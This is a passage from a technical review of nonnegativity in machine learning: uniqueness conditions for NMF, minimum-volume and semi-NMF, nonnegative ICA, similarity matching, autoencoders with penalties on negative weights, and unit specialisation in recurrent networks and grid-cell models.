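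### Which conditions can be checked

The three main results for plain NMF concern exact factorisations in which the number of units equals the rank of the data. They differ in strength and in how much work they take to apply.

| Condition on both W and H | What it establishes | How hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| No unit's nonzero entries include all the places where another unit's are nonzero | necessary; also sufficient for two units | easy |
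| Separable | sufficient | easy |
| Sufficiently scattered | sufficient | NP-hard in general |

Two-sided separability is easy to check because it can be read directly from the data. X must contain r pixels and r images such that each of these pixels is lit in exactly one of these images. The other conditions concern W and H, so they can be checked only after computing an exact factorisation. If that factorisation is sufficiently scattered on both sides, every other exact factorisation is the same up to order and scale. If it is not, it may still be unique, because the condition is not necessary for uniqueness.

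Fu and colleagues recast the check for the codes as finding the list x with the greatest Euclidean length, among those whose entries sum to 1 and whose product with every code is nonnegative. The condition holds if the maximum occurs only at lists with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The problem is non-convex, so an ordinary search may miss the true maximum. Gillis and Luce (2024), in *Checking the Sufficiently Scattered Condition using a Global Non-Convex Optimization Software*, solved it with Gurobi, a commercial program that can certify a global optimum. This gave answers in reasonable time for synthetic data and real hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths at each pixel, when the number of units was not too large.

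The condition may be common in sparse data. It requires each unit to be zero in at least r − 1 items, and Huang and colleagues observed that meeting this minimum was nearly always enough to satisfy the condition in random matrices. Fu and colleagues ran a similar test with 500 random codes and found a sharp transition as the number of zeros increased. But both tests placed the zeros at random. In photographs of faces, the eyes and the mouth nearly always appear together, so the zeros needed to separate them may be missing even if there are plenty elsewhere.

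A factorisation can also be only partly unique. Gillis and Rajkó proved conditions under which one component is uniquely determined even though others can vary. This case has long interested chemists, who may need the spectrum of only one compound in a mixture. For factorisations with nonnegative codes and unrestricted weights, *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) later derived a necessary and sufficient condition for uniqueness.

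### Minimum-volume factorisation

The requirement that W contain zeros is a serious problem in remote sensing, because most materials reflect some light at every wavelength. In 1994, Maurice Craig proposed instead choosing the components that enclose the data as tightly as possible. If each code sums to 1, the data lie inside a simplex with the components at its corners (a triangle for three components). Craig reasoned that the smallest such simplex has the true components as its corners, provided that the data spread out well enough inside it.

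Minimum-volume NMF makes this precise:

minimise det(WᵀW), subject to X = WH, H ≥ 0 and every code summing to 1

The determinant measures the squared volume spanned by the components, up to a constant. Two groups proved in 2015 that Craig's idea is correct. In Fu and colleagues' version, the solution is unique and correct if the codes are sufficiently scattered and the components are linearly independent. W need not contain zeros and can even have negative entries. The method is therefore a form of semi-NMF, and only the sign constraint on the code matters.

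Codes do not sum to 1 in every application, and rescaling the data to make them do so works only if W is nonnegative. Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos (2017), in *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, removed this restriction by requiring each unit's activities to sum to 1 over the whole dataset. One can always arrange this by rescaling the unit and its component in opposite directions. Their proof shows how nonnegativity and volume work together:

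1. Let H be the true code and H′ = AH another candidate, with components W′ = WA⁻¹. Since each unit's activities sum to 1 in both codes, the entries in each row of A also sum to 1.
2. The activities in H′ are nonnegative, so each row of A has a nonnegative product with every true code. Because those codes surround the ice-cream cone, the length of each row can be no greater than the sum of its entries, which is 1.
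3. The determinant of A is at most the product of the lengths of its rows, in absolute value, so it is at most 1.
4. The new volume measure det(W′ᵀW′) equals det(WᵀW) divided by det(A)². It is therefore at least as large as the true one. By the rule about rotated copies, the two are equal only if A reorders the units.

In step 2, nonnegativity limits how far the rows of A can stretch. The volume criterion then supplies the remaining constraint, which in plain NMF comes from zeros in W.

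Fu and colleagues illustrate the practical difference by comparing two methods on 1,683 news articles. They used latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard topic model with no known uniqueness guarantee, and AnchorFree, whose guarantee rests on a similar argument about determinants. Latent Dirichlet allocation put a strike at General Motors and a school shooting in Arkansas into the same topic, and spread words about the 1998 White House scandal over several topics. AnchorFree gave each of these stories its own topic and also separated a space shuttle mission and a basketball final. This example shows only five topics from one collection of articles, so it doesn't establish how often the problem occurs.

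### Noise and tables with more dimensions

All these guarantees assume that the data fit the model exactly. In *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition*, Barbarino, Gillis and Saha (2025) gave the first conditions under which the guarantees for minimum-volume NMF are robust to noise. The ordinary sufficiently scattered condition is too weak, because however small the noise, there are datasets whose codes satisfy it but whose minimum-volume solution is far from the true factors.

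Barbarino and colleagues therefore enlarged the round cone. They replaced √(r − 1) in its definition with a smaller number p and kept the part of the larger cone that lies inside the orthant. In the triangle, the circle grows from the inscribed circle at p = √2 to one through the corners at p = 1, where the condition is separability. They proved that, with at least three units and any p below √(r − 1), the error in the components has a bound that grows with the square root of the noise, provided the noise is sufficiently small. Close to separability, the bound improves to a term proportional to the noise plus a term for the remaining distance from separability.

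When there are many units, the theorem holds only if the noise is very small. The limit on the noise includes the factor 1/r⁹ᐟ², which falls about 225-fold when the number of units, r, rises from 3 to 10. The limit also goes to zero as p approaches √(r − 1). These are worst-case guarantees, and factorisation may tolerate more noise on real data, but the theorem gives little reason to trust a noisy factorisation with dozens of units.

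Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Identifiability of Nonnegative Tensor Decompositions via Positive Scattering*, extended the theory to tensors, which are tables with three or more directions, such as light intensity by wavelength, position and time. Each component of a tensor has one nonnegative pattern per direction. For every group S of two or more components, Wang and Yuan add two numbers:

- β(S) counts linear dimensions. For each direction, take the dimension of the space that the group's patterns span and subtract 1, then add the results.
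- τ(S), the positive scattering term, measures how much further these spaces would have to grow before the pattern of zeros allowed the components to mix.

The nonnegative decomposition is unique if β(S) + τ(S) is at least 2|S| − 1 for every group S, where |S| is the number of components in the group. If the sum is at least 2|S| − 2, no decomposition has fewer nonnegative components.

Matrices have two directions, so β(S) is at most 2|S| − 2. Linear independence can therefore show that the number of components is minimal, but it always falls one short of proving uniqueness, as expected from the rotation problem. The missing 1 has to come from nonnegativity, through τ(S), and Wang and Yuan prove that it does for every group exactly when both factors are separable. With three directions, β(S) can reach 3|S| − 3, which is enough to prove uniqueness without using nonnegativity.

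The new criterion helps in practice with sparse tensors, where it proves uniqueness in cases that the older dimension counts do not cover. For matrices, it reduces to a condition stricter than sufficient scattering, so it does not add to the images or documents for which NMF is known to be unique.

### Unique components that are not parts

Uniqueness also depends on the criterion used to choose among the solutions. For the images (1, 1, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, 1, 1), the only minimum-volume NMF solution is the two images themselves. With every code summing to 1, they span a third of the area that the half-pictures do. If the half-pictures generated the data, this solution is wrong, because both units were active in both images and the codes had none of the zeros that the theorem requires. *Identification of NMF by choosing maximum-volume basis vectors* raises this objection for highly mixed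 data in general and proposes choosing the largest volume instead. In this example, that choice gives the half-pictures, which are also a unique solution.

Plain NMF can also have a unique solution whose components are not parts. For example, a collection might contain two photographs of whole faces and many blends of the two. Each photograph has 361 pixels, of which exactly one is black, in a different place in each photograph. With two components, this collection passes Gillis and Rajkó's test, so NMF has exactly one solution, and each component is a whole face covering 360 of the 361 pixels.

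## Nonnegative sources, nonnegative weights and penalties, 2002 to 2017

NMF requires both matrices to be nonnegative, so it cannot describe an influence that raises some measurements and lowers others. Suppose that a heater warms both ends of a room equally, while a fan blows warm air from one end to the other. A thermometer at each end shows the change from the usual temperature:

x₁ = s₁ + s₂

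x₂ = s₁ − s₂

Here s₁ is the heater's setting and s₂ is the fan's, each between 0 and 1. Neither setting is negative, but the fan's weights are (1, −1), and the second reading is negative whenever the fan's setting is higher than the heater's.

Such data need a nonnegative code with weights of either sign, and Mark Plumbley showed in 2002 how to find one. From 2012, other researchers applied the nonnegativity constraint to the weights of neural networks. Whether the constraint applies to the code or to the weights affects what the units come to represent.

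### Rotating until nothing is negative

Plumbley's method, nonnegative ICA, assumes that the factors are independent as well as nonnegative. Plumbley (2002), in *Conditions for nonnegative independent component analysis*, showed that two steps then recover them:

1. Whiten the data, but do not subtract the mean.
2. Rotate the result until no value is negative.

After whitening, only a rotation or reflection remains to be found. Let the data be x = As, where each factor in s is scaled to have variance 1, and let V be the whitening matrix. The whitened data are VAs, with covariance (VA)(VA)ᵀ. Whitening makes this covariance the identity matrix, so VA is orthogonal.

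If the heater and fan settings are independent and spread evenly, the two readings are already uncorrelated and have equal variance, so whitening only rescales them. Plotted against each other, the readings fill a square with corners at (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (1, −1). Turning the square 45 degrees anticlockwise about the origin puts it in the positive quadrant, where one coordinate is the fan's setting and the other is the heater's, up to scale.

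ICA normally subtracts the mean before whitening. Doing so here would make the second step impossible, because a nonnegative quantity with a mean of zero must always be zero.

The second step works because the factors are well-grounded, so each comes arbitrarily close to zero. Let y = Qs be the result of some rotation or reflection Q of the true factors, and suppose that y is never negative:

1. Q has no negative entries. If the entry in row i and column j were negative, yᵢ would be negative whenever factor j was well above zero and all the other factors were close enough to zero. Independent, well-grounded factors take such values with positive probability.
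2. No two rows of Q have a nonzero entry in the same column. The rows are at right angles, so the products of their matching entries add up to zero. None of these products is negative, so each must be zero.
3. Q has as many rows as columns, and no row is empty, so each row has exactly one nonzero entry. The rows have length 1, so that entry is 1, and Q only reorders the factors.

The method uses the covariance and the signs of the outputs, without measuring how far anything is from Gaussian. *Advances in Independent Component Analysis and Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* points out that ordinary ICA can return a factor with its sign flipped, whereas this method cannot, because both the factors and the outputs are nonnegative.

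To find the rotation, Plumbley (2003), in *Algorithms for nonnegative independent component analysis*, minimised a reconstruction error. For a whitened item z and an orthogonal matrix R, the error is the average of

‖z − Rᵀ max(0, Rz)‖²

Since R preserves lengths, this equals the sum of the squared negative outputs, which is zero when no output is negative. The term Rᵀ max(0, Rz) is also the output of a small ReLU autoencoder that uses the same weights for encoding and decoding.

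Plumbley adapted a learning rule from neural-network versions of PCA. The rule strengthens the connections between active units and the parts of the input that the reconstruction still lacks. The existing convergence proof did not cover Plumbley's version, because the proof assumed a smooth activation function that treats positive and negative inputs symmetrically. Oja and Plumbley (2004) proved in *Blind Separation of Positive Sources by Globally Convergent Gradient Search* that a gradient method restricted to orthogonal matrices reaches the true factors.

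Another option is to rotate one pair of axes at a time. Plumbley (2002), in *Non-Negative and Geodesic approaches to Independent Component Analysis*, compares this to a torque. Every data point with one positive and one negative coordinate pushes the axes round with a force proportional to the product of those coordinates. When he separated mixed images, this method stopped after 22 passes through the data, while he ran the PCA-style rule for 200.

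### Semi-NMF

Semi-NMF drops the assumption of independence. Ding, Li and Jordan introduced it for data of mixed sign in *Convex and semi-nonnegative matrix factorizations* (2010). It minimises the same squared error as NMF, ‖X − WH‖², with H nonnegative and W unconstrained.

Semi-NMF requires only the code to be nonnegative, which by itself rules out very little. Any PCA solution has a semi-NMF equivalent that fits the data exactly as well. Adding a large enough constant to each unit's activity removes all the negative values, and an extra unit with constant activity has a component that subtracts everything the constants added. Apart from the extra unit, every unit mixes the factors just as it did before. Nonnegative ICA does not allow this because its outputs must be a rotation of the whitened data, with nothing added.

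Choosing between semi-NMF solutions therefore requires a further criterion. Ding and colleagues emphasised semi-NMF's connection with K-means, a clustering method that assigns each item to the nearest of several averages. K-means is the special case of semi-NMF in which each item has one active unit, with an activity of 1. Relaxing this rule lets an item belong to several clusters to different degrees. When most items still have one dominant unit, the components remain close to cluster averages, which people can usually interpret.

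A minimum-volume criterion is another way to choose a solution, and it makes the solution unique when the codes are sufficiently scattered. Fu and colleagues treat the model with signed weights as a simple extension of NMF, because many of NMF's uniqueness results and algorithms carry over to it. They use it, for example, to find overlapping communities in a social network. The data are eigenvectors of the table of who knows whom, so their entries can be positive or negative, but the code is nonnegative and gives each person's degree of membership in each community.

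Letting the weights be negative does not make the computation easier. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms* (2014) proves that semi-NMF is NP-hard even with a single unit. One-unit NMF, by contrast, is easy because the best one-component approximation to nonnegative data can always be nonnegative. The paper also shows that some semi-NMF problems have no best solution.

### Matching similarities

Pehlevan and colleagues returned to Plumbley's problem and looked for a method neurons could carry out. A neuron has to respond to each input before the next one arrives, and a synapse can change based only on the activity of the two neurons it joins. Plumbley's PCA-style rule breaks the second requirement because each weight change depends on a reconstruction that all the units contribute to.

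Their solution avoids searching for a rotation. Let Z contain the whitened data, with one column per item. The matrix ZᵀZ then contains the inner product of every pair of items, a measure of how similar they are. Nonnegative similarity matching looks for a code with the same similarities:

minimise ‖ZᵀZ − HᵀH‖², subject to H ≥ 0

Whitened data are a rotation or reflection of the true factors, and neither operation changes inner products, so the true factors match the similarities exactly. The nonnegativity constraint also pushes dissimilar items onto different units. If two items have an inner product of zero, no unit can be active for both in an exact match, because nonnegative activities have no negative products to cancel the positive ones.

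Pehlevan and colleagues note that their argument requires only that the factors be uncorrelated. This guarantees that the true factors are a solution, but not that they are the only one. Suppose that three factors evenly fill a ball of radius 1 centred on the point (1, 1, 1). They are uncorrelated, and each comes arbitrarily close to zero, but no two do so together. Rotating the ball about the line from the origin through its centre leaves it in place. Every such rotation gives a nonnegative code with the right similarities, and nearly all of them mix the three factors. Pehlevan and colleagues acknowledge that uniqueness is hard to establish. Plumbley's theorem excludes cases like the ball by requiring the factors to be independent.

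For data that arrive one item at a time, the objective leads to a network. Each unit repeatedly updates its activity to

hᵢ ← max(0, Σⱼ Fᵢⱼzⱼ − Σₖ Lᵢₖhₖ)

until the activities settle. F contains the weights from the whitened input, which can have either sign. L contains the connections between units, which are inhibitory. The ReLU follows directly from the constraint, because this formula gives the best nonnegative value for one activity when the others are fixed.

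Each weight is a running average of the product of two activities, divided by the average squared activity of the receiving unit. Units that are often active together therefore inhibit each other more strongly. Units that follow independent factors still inhibit each other somewhat, because the average product of two nonnegative activities is positive. For two such factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, the inhibitory weight settles at 0.75.

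An earlier layer whitens the data with the help of a separate group of interneurons. That layer's units are linear and can have negative activities, so only the second layer satisfies the nonnegativity constraint. *Biologically plausible single-layer networks for nonnegative independent component analysis* (Lipshutz, Pehlevan and Chklovskii, 2020) later combined the two steps. One of its networks adds the nonnegativity constraint directly to the whitening objective and keeps the interneurons. The other replaces ZᵀZ with XᵀC⁺X, where C⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the data's covariance matrix. This gives the same similarities without computing Z, but each neuron needs two compartments.

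Pehlevan and colleagues tested the two-layer network on mixtures of 3 to 10 artificial factors, each zero half the time and otherwise spread evenly over a fixed range. After 100,000 samples, the network recovered the factors at least as well as four competing online methods, including nonnegative PCA, and its advantage tended to grow with the number of factors. However, factors that are so often zero suit the method well. The researchers also chose the learning rates for all five methods by searching for low error against the true factors, which nobody would know in a real application.

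Photographs were a harder test, because few of their pixels are near zero. Pehlevan and colleagues mixed four natural scenes with 16 random weights, 7 of them negative, and treated each scene as one factor and each pixel position as one item. The network recovered the scenes much more accurately than nonnegative PCA or a standard ICA method. But it needed 5,000 passes through the 3,969 pixels, which is a lot of repetition for a model of how a brain learns from a stream of new input.

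Similarity matching sometimes represents one factor with many units. *Convex Efficient Coding* describes a 2018 result by Sengupta and colleagues for variables such as direction around a circle. With unlimited units, the best nonnegative code has many units, each active only near one value, much as each place cell in a rat's brain responds to one location.

### Penalising negative weights

Applying the sign constraint to a network's weights is closer to the original idea of NMF, because a component with no negative weights can only add to the reconstruction. *Deep Learning of Part-based Representation of Data Using Sparse Autoencoders with Nonnegativity Constraints* (Hosseini-Asl, Zurada and Nasraoui, 2016) describes two earlier examples. In 2012, Lemme and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with a hard limit against negative weights. Its encoder and decoder shared their weights, and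 its output layer was linear. In 2014, Chorowski and Zurada trained classifiers with nonnegative weights. These networks learned characteristic pieces of handwritten digits and meaningful groups of words from text, but their accuracy was slightly lower.

Some loss of accuracy is understandable, because if every weight is nonnegative and the activation function never decreases, making a pixel brighter can never reduce a unit's activity. A digit 8 contains most of the ink of a 3, so an image of an 8 will strongly activate a unit that detects a 3. In an ordinary network, that unit can have negative weights where only the 8 has ink. A network with nonnegative weights depends instead on competition between classes at the output, where strong evidence for an 8 lowers the probability of a 3. The same restriction makes the units easier to interpret, because each unit responds only to what is present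 in the input, and its weights show what that is.

Hosseini-Asl and colleagues used a soft penalty instead of a hard limit. Their autoencoder has separate encoding and decoding weights and passes every unit's input through the logistic function, which gives values between 0 and 1. The code is therefore nonnegative whatever the weights are. The training loss adds three terms:

- the squared reconstruction error;
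- a sparsity penalty that keeps each unit's average activity near 0.05;
- a penalty (α/2) Σ f(w) over all the weights, where f(w) is w² if w is negative and 0 otherwise.

The last term replaces ordinary weight decay, which penalises the square of every weight. The new term pulls a negative weight w towards zero with a force of α|w|, which weakens as the weight approaches zero, so a weight can stay somewhat negative if that improves the reconstruction. In the main experiments α was 0.003, so a weight would settle at −0.1 if lowering it further reduced the rest of the loss at a rate of 0.0003. A penalty proportional to |w|, like the one Whittington and colleagues later applied to negative activities, pulls with a constant force until the weight reaches zero.

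### What the penalty changed

Hosseini-Asl and colleagues compared their network with an ordinary sparse autoencoder, Lemme and colleagues' network and NMF. They used handwritten digits, the ORL faces, photographs of toys and Reuters news stories. For classification, they stacked two autoencoders, or used only one for the news stories, trained a classifier on the resulting code and fine-tuned the whole network.

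| Measure | Sparse autoencoder | Hard limit (Lemme and colleagues) | Soft penalty | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error, digits | 7.50 | 4.38 | 1.88 | 2.81 |
| Reconstruction error, faces | 8.64 | 15.74 | 5.49 | 7.57 |
| Accuracy on digits before fine-tuning (%) | 52.8 | 69.7 | 84.8 | – |
| Accuracy on digits after fine-tuning (%) | 97.3 | 97.2 | 97.9 | – |
| Accuracy on toys before fine-tuning (%) | 20.0 | 19.9 | 75.5 | – |
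| Accuracy on toys after fine-tuning (%) | 87.3 | 79.0 | 87.8 | – |
| Accuracy on news after fine-tuning (%) | 78.6 | – | 81.2 | – |

The effect on parts was clearest for the faces. NMF and the hard limit produced mostly whole faces, as Li and colleagues and Hoyer had found with NMF on the same photographs. The soft penalty produced sparser patterns, but most still contained several features, such as an eye, a nose and a mouth. Raising α from 0.003 to 0.3 broke the faces into smaller pieces. Because only α changed, this is good evidence that the penalty promotes parts, at least when the network also has a sparsity penalty.

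On the digits, the penalised network learned strokes and dots, whereas many units of the ordinary sparse autoencoder learned blurred versions of whole digits. The penalised network's weights and activities were also sparser. The comparison with the other nonnegative methods is less clear. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues first call their patterns more localised than those of NMF and the hard limit, but a few sentences later they call those two methods' patterns more local and harder to recognise as strokes.

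For the news stories, they gave the network 200 words and 15 units, and showed seven units that matched topics. The highest-weighted words were "oil" and "barrel" for one unit and "grain" and "wheat" for another. The separation was imperfect, since the unit for company acquisitions also had "barrel" and "barley" among its top 20 words.

The autoencoder with the nonnegativity penalty probably reconstructed its input better than the ordinary one because the ordinary one was constrained too, by weight decay on every weight. The new penalty leaves positive weights free to grow, and this alone could reduce the error. The comparison did not include an autoencoder with neither penalty, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from nonnegativity.

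The networks differed greatly in accuracy before fine-tuning. On the toys, the ordinary autoencoder and the hard limit did no better than guessing among the five classes. Fine-tuning removed most of the gap between the penalised and ordinary networks, leaving 0.6 percentage points on the digits, 0.5 on the toys and about 2.6 on the news stories. A denoising autoencoder, which learns to repair corrupted inputs, reached 88.1 per cent on the toys without any sign constraint. The penalised network still converged faster on the digits, needing 97 iterations of fine-tuning, while the networks without this penalty used all 400 allowed.

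Hosseini-Asl and colleagues also relaxed the constraint during fine-tuning. They penalised negative weights only in the final classifier, and 5.76 per cent of the first-layer weights became negative. The final accuracies therefore show that nonnegative weights can be a good starting point for training, but not that a network can keep all its weights nonnegative without losing accuracy. Chorowski and Zurada's slightly lower accuracy suggests that the constraint reduces accuracy slightly.

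The hard limit did worse than the soft penalty on every measure in the table. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues attribute this to the hard limit forcing the network to learn more complex patterns. However, the two networks also differ in whether the encoder and decoder share weights, in the output function and in the training procedure, any of which could have affected the results. NMF also has a hard limit, and its reconstruction errors were much closer to those of the soft penalty.

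### Single factors without parts

The heater and fan example shows why signed weights can separate factors without producing parts. Nonnegative ICA gives each device its own unit, so the code is disentangled. But the heater's component covers both thermometers, and the fan's adds at one end and subtracts at the other, so neither is a part in Lee and Seung's sense. Pehlevan and colleagues give a visual example from Plumbley's work: a shadow darkens whatever lies behind it, so its component has to subtract light.

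With nonnegative weights, a unit's component can look like a part even if the unit's activity depends on several factors. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues judged the components by eye and by their sparseness, and did not test whether each unit's activity depended on more than one factor. Pehlevan and colleagues knew the true factors and measured how accurately the units recovered them, but these factors were entire signals or scenes rather than parts of them.

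## Units that specialise in trained recurrent networks and models of brain cells, 2016 to 2025

Researchers who design a task know which variables it involves, so after training a network on it, they can measure how each unit responds to those variables instead of judging its weights by eye. Neuroscientists study model networks this way because many of the cells they record have an identifiable function. As a rat explores a room, a place cell fires in one location, while a grid cell fires in many locations that form a hexagonal lattice. An object-vector cell fires when the rat is at a certain distance and direction from any object.

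### Hexagons from nonnegative weights

In *Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs*, Dordek, Soudry and colleagues (2016) asked whether grid cells could get their pattern from place cells. In their model, a simulated animal wanders a square box, and 625 place cells send signals to one output unit. The learning rule makes the unit's weights converge to the first principal component of its input. Most real connections from place cells to the grid cells' region are excitatory, so a second version of the model resets any negative weight to zero.

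The unconstrained weights formed a square grid when plotted at the positions of the place cells, and the nonnegative weights formed a hexagonal one. The network's average score for hexagonal symmetry rose from 0.30 without the constraint to 1.07 with it, while its average on a similar score for squares fell from 0.73 to 0.07. Calculating the principal components without a neural network gave much the same result.

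The learning rule favours weights that make the output vary as much as possible for a fixed sum of squared weights. In one version of the model, each place cell has a negative surround that balances its positive centre, so equal weights on all the place cells produce no output. Weights that rise and fall in waves of one particular spacing produce the most. Without a sign constraint, the square box favours waves at right angles to each other, which add up to a square pattern.

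Nonnegative weights need a constant added to the waves to lift their troughs to zero. The constant uses up part of the sum of squares and contributes nothing to the output, so the best pattern is one with shallow troughs. For waves of height 1, the comparison is as follows:

| Pattern | Lowest point of the waves | Constant needed | Share of squared weight left for the waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wave (stripes) | −1 | 1 | 1/3 |
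| Two waves at right angles (squares) | −2 | 2 | 1/5 |
| Three waves 60 degrees apart (hexagons) | −1.5 | 1.5 | 2/5 |

Three waves can add up to a height of 3, but their troughs never coincide, so their sum never falls below −1.5. Adding weaker, finer waves raises all three shares and narrows the gap. For an idealised large box, Dordek and colleagues found a hexagonal pattern with a share of about 51 per cent and proved that stripes and squares cannot exceed 50 per cent. The margin is small, but in simulations the network reached hexagons even when it started from stripes or squares.

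The balanced input is essential, since place cells with a simple positive bump did not produce hexagons. The constraint applies only to the weights, so the output can still be negative. Because the model has only one unit and one variable, the animal's position, it shows that a sign constraint can change the shape of a unit's response, but not that it makes different units represent different variables.

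### One network, twenty tasks

Testing for specialisation requires a network that performs several tasks. In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained recurrent networks, whose units feed back to one another over time, with each network learning 20 tasks adapted from animal experiments. Some tasks required the network to remember a direction, while others required it to choose the stronger of two stimuli or respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus. An extra input indicated which task to perform. The main networks had 256 units and used softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), a smooth version of the ReLU whose output is always positive.

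For each unit and task, Yang and colleagues calculated the task variance, which measures how much the unit's activity varies with the stimulus. They then grouped units with similar variances across the 20 tasks and found about 15 clusters in an example network. One cluster served the tasks that required an opposite response, and silencing it mainly impaired performance on those tasks. The clusters generally matched processes that several tasks share, and few were specific to a single task.

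To compare two tasks, A and B, they calculated for each unit

(variance in A − variance in B) / (variance in A + variance in B)

which is 1 for a unit that varies only in task A, −1 for a unit that varies only in task B, and 0 for a unit that varies equally in both. They applied it to two decision tasks with the same stimuli, each containing two kinds of information. The tasks differ only in which kind the network must ignore. The values fell into three groups, near 1, −1 and 0. Silencing the units near 1 made the network fail task A but left the other decision tasks intact, while silencing the units near 0 harmed all of them.

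This specialisation depends on the choice of axes. When Yang and colleagues multiplied the activities by a random orthogonal matrix, which preserves all the information, the distributions of these values clearly changed.

They then trained 256 networks to find out what produces the clusters, one for each combination of four activation functions, two architectures, two kinds of starting weights, four strengths of penalty on the weights and four on the activities. The activation function mattered most. More than 80 per cent of the networks with ReLU or softplus had more than five clusters. About 80 per cent of those with tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1, had only two, the minimum the method could return.

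However, networks with a rectified tanh, max(0, tanh x), also mostly had two clusters. This function is never negative, but like tanh it saturates, levelling off at 1 for large inputs. Nonnegativity alone was therefore not enough to produce many clusters. The comparison has a weakness, because no ordinary recurrent network with tanh or rectified tanh learned all 20 tasks, so the results for those functions come only from gated networks, which have extra variables controlling how fast each unit changes. Yang and colleagues left the reason for the difference open.

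### Clusters that do not line up with units

The number of clusters can also be misleading, because a network might divide its work into separate modules but place them along directions that each combine many units. Every unit would then appear to take part in everything.

In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) found that tanh networks reuse dynamical motifs across tasks. They trained networks on 15 similar tasks, with three networks for each of 48 combinations of settings. A dynamical motif is a pattern of activity over time that carries out one step of a computation. For example, several tasks that required the network to remember a direction used the same ring of stable states, with one position on the ring for each direction.

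Driscoll and colleagues measured each unit's variance separately for the stimulus, memory and response periods of every task. They measured specialisation as the proportion of these values below 15 per cent of the maximum. This proportion was high in networks with nonnegative activation functions but not in networks with tanh. They also compared the patterns of variance across task periods. The tanh networks had clusters similar to those in the other networks, but these clusters did not align with the units.

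The earlier cluster counts therefore need not mean that tanh stops a network from dividing a problem into parts, because the network may divide it in a way that isn't visible in any single unit.

Driscoll and colleagues argue that motifs that might interfere with each other need to occupy directions at right angles. With two tanh units, the activity patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles even though both units are active in both patterns. As in similarity matching, nonnegative patterns at right angles cannot share an active unit, so motifs separated in this way must use different units.

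Their explanation includes a penalty on activity, and most of the networks they analysed had one. But Yang and colleagues varied a different activity penalty, including setting it to zero, and this changed the number of clusters much less than changing the activation function did. The explicit penalty may therefore matter less than the explanation suggests, although training can favour low activity without one.

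When the clusters lined up with units, silencing a cluster affected some tasks much more than others. Removing one cluster harmed only tasks with a delayed response, because it disrupted the motif that turns a remembered direction into an output. Removing another cluster, which was active for opposite responses, barely changed the network's behaviour in tasks with ordinary responses.

### Grid cells and object-vector cells

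Whittington and colleagues tested whether the same separation could explain distinct types of brain cell. They proved that nonnegativity and low energy together favour representing independent factors in separate units. In a room where objects can appear anywhere, an animal's location and its position relative to the objects vary independently, so the theorem suggests that different cells should represent them.

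The simulated world had 256 locations in a 16 by 16 square and up to eight objects, whose positions changed from one world to the next. The model learned a code for each location and had to use it to predict the location, whether an object was there, and which step led towards the nearest object. Another term in the loss trained the code for each location to follow from a neighbour's code and the step between them, much as an animal can update its position from its own movements. The loss also penalised the squared activities and weights.

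With a ReLU, two types of unit emerged. Some had grid-like patterns that stayed the same wherever the objects were. Others responded at particular positions around the objects, stopped responding when the objects disappeared, and shifted their patterns when the objects moved. With a linear activation function, the units formed a single type, with irregular patterns that had several peaks.

Whittington and colleagues measured this by correlating each unit's spatial pattern across different arrangements of objects. In the ReLU model, the correlations formed two groups, one high and one low. The high group had high grid scores, while the low group responded consistently around objects. The linear model produced only one group. (When the objects always stayed in the same places, the grid patterns in the ReLU model warped towards them.)

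A linear function does not saturate, so saturation cannot explain this result. But replacing the ReLU also removes the model's only nonlinearity from the rule that links neighbouring locations, so the comparison does not show that the sign of the activities is the only cause.

### Sign, saturation and sparsity

A ReLU also sets many activities to exactly zero, and sparse codes can separate factors even without a sign constraint. Whittington and colleagues tested whether sparsity alone was enough in a simpler network with six independent, uniformly distributed factors, replacing the nonnegativity constraint with the absolute-value penalty from sparse coding. No strength of this penalty separated the factors.

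A sparsity penalty on absolute activity can be lower when units mix factors. For example, if two factors are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and each unit carries one of them, the average absolute activities add up to 1. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, so that one unit carries the scaled sum and the other the scaled difference, the total falls to about 0.94. But when each item belonged to exactly one of six categories, the same kind of penalty gave the categories separate units, as nonnegativity did.

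The sigmoid has the same S-shape as tanh but ranges from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1, so comparing the two shows the effect of removing negative activations while keeping saturation. Tolmachev and Engel (2025), in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, trained recurrent networks of 100 units with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh on three tasks. They compared the best 50 networks of each kind by how similar their units' responses were. They also compared networks with and without a rule requiring each unit to be either excitatory or inhibitory.

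One task presented information about motion and colour and required the network to ignore one of them. On this task, the sigmoid networks resembled the ReLU networks more than the tanh networks. In both ReLU and sigmoid networks, the context signal inhibited the units that carried irrelevant information. In tanh networks, it saturated those units, so irrelevant information could no longer change their activity. As expected from this difference, an unusually strong irrelevant stimulus biased the decisions of ReLU and sigmoid networks but not those of tanh networks.

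This suggests that sign matters more than saturation, but the rectified tanh result suggests the opposite. The two experiments measured different things, since Tolmachev and Engel compared whole sets of responses and did not count specialised clusters. Their results for the other two tasks are also less clear. They report that sigmoid networks were consistently closer to ReLU than to tanh networks, but later write that sigmoid and ReLU solutions were often as different as sigmoid and tanh solutions. Some differences between activation functions also existed before training, and training amplified them.

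The comparisons change different combinations of properties:

| Comparison | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rectified tanh and tanh (Yang and colleagues) | sign and exact zeros | few clusters with either |
| ReLU and rectified tanh (Yang and colleagues) | saturation, and often the architecture | usually more clusters with ReLU |
| Softplus and tanh (Driscoll and colleagues) | sign and saturation | clusters line up with units only with softplus |
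| ReLU and linear (Whittington and colleagues) | sign, exact zeros and nonlinearity | two cell types only with ReLU |
| Sigmoid and tanh (Tolmachev and Engel) | sign and steepness | different circuits in the motion and colour task |

Each of these comparisons between activation functions changes something besides the sign. The sparsity test comes closest to separating nonnegativity from a related property, but it used a feedforward network and evenly spread factors. Regularisation is easier to rule out as the main cause of the clusters, because Yang and colleagues varied its strength separately from the activation function.

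### What mixed units can compute

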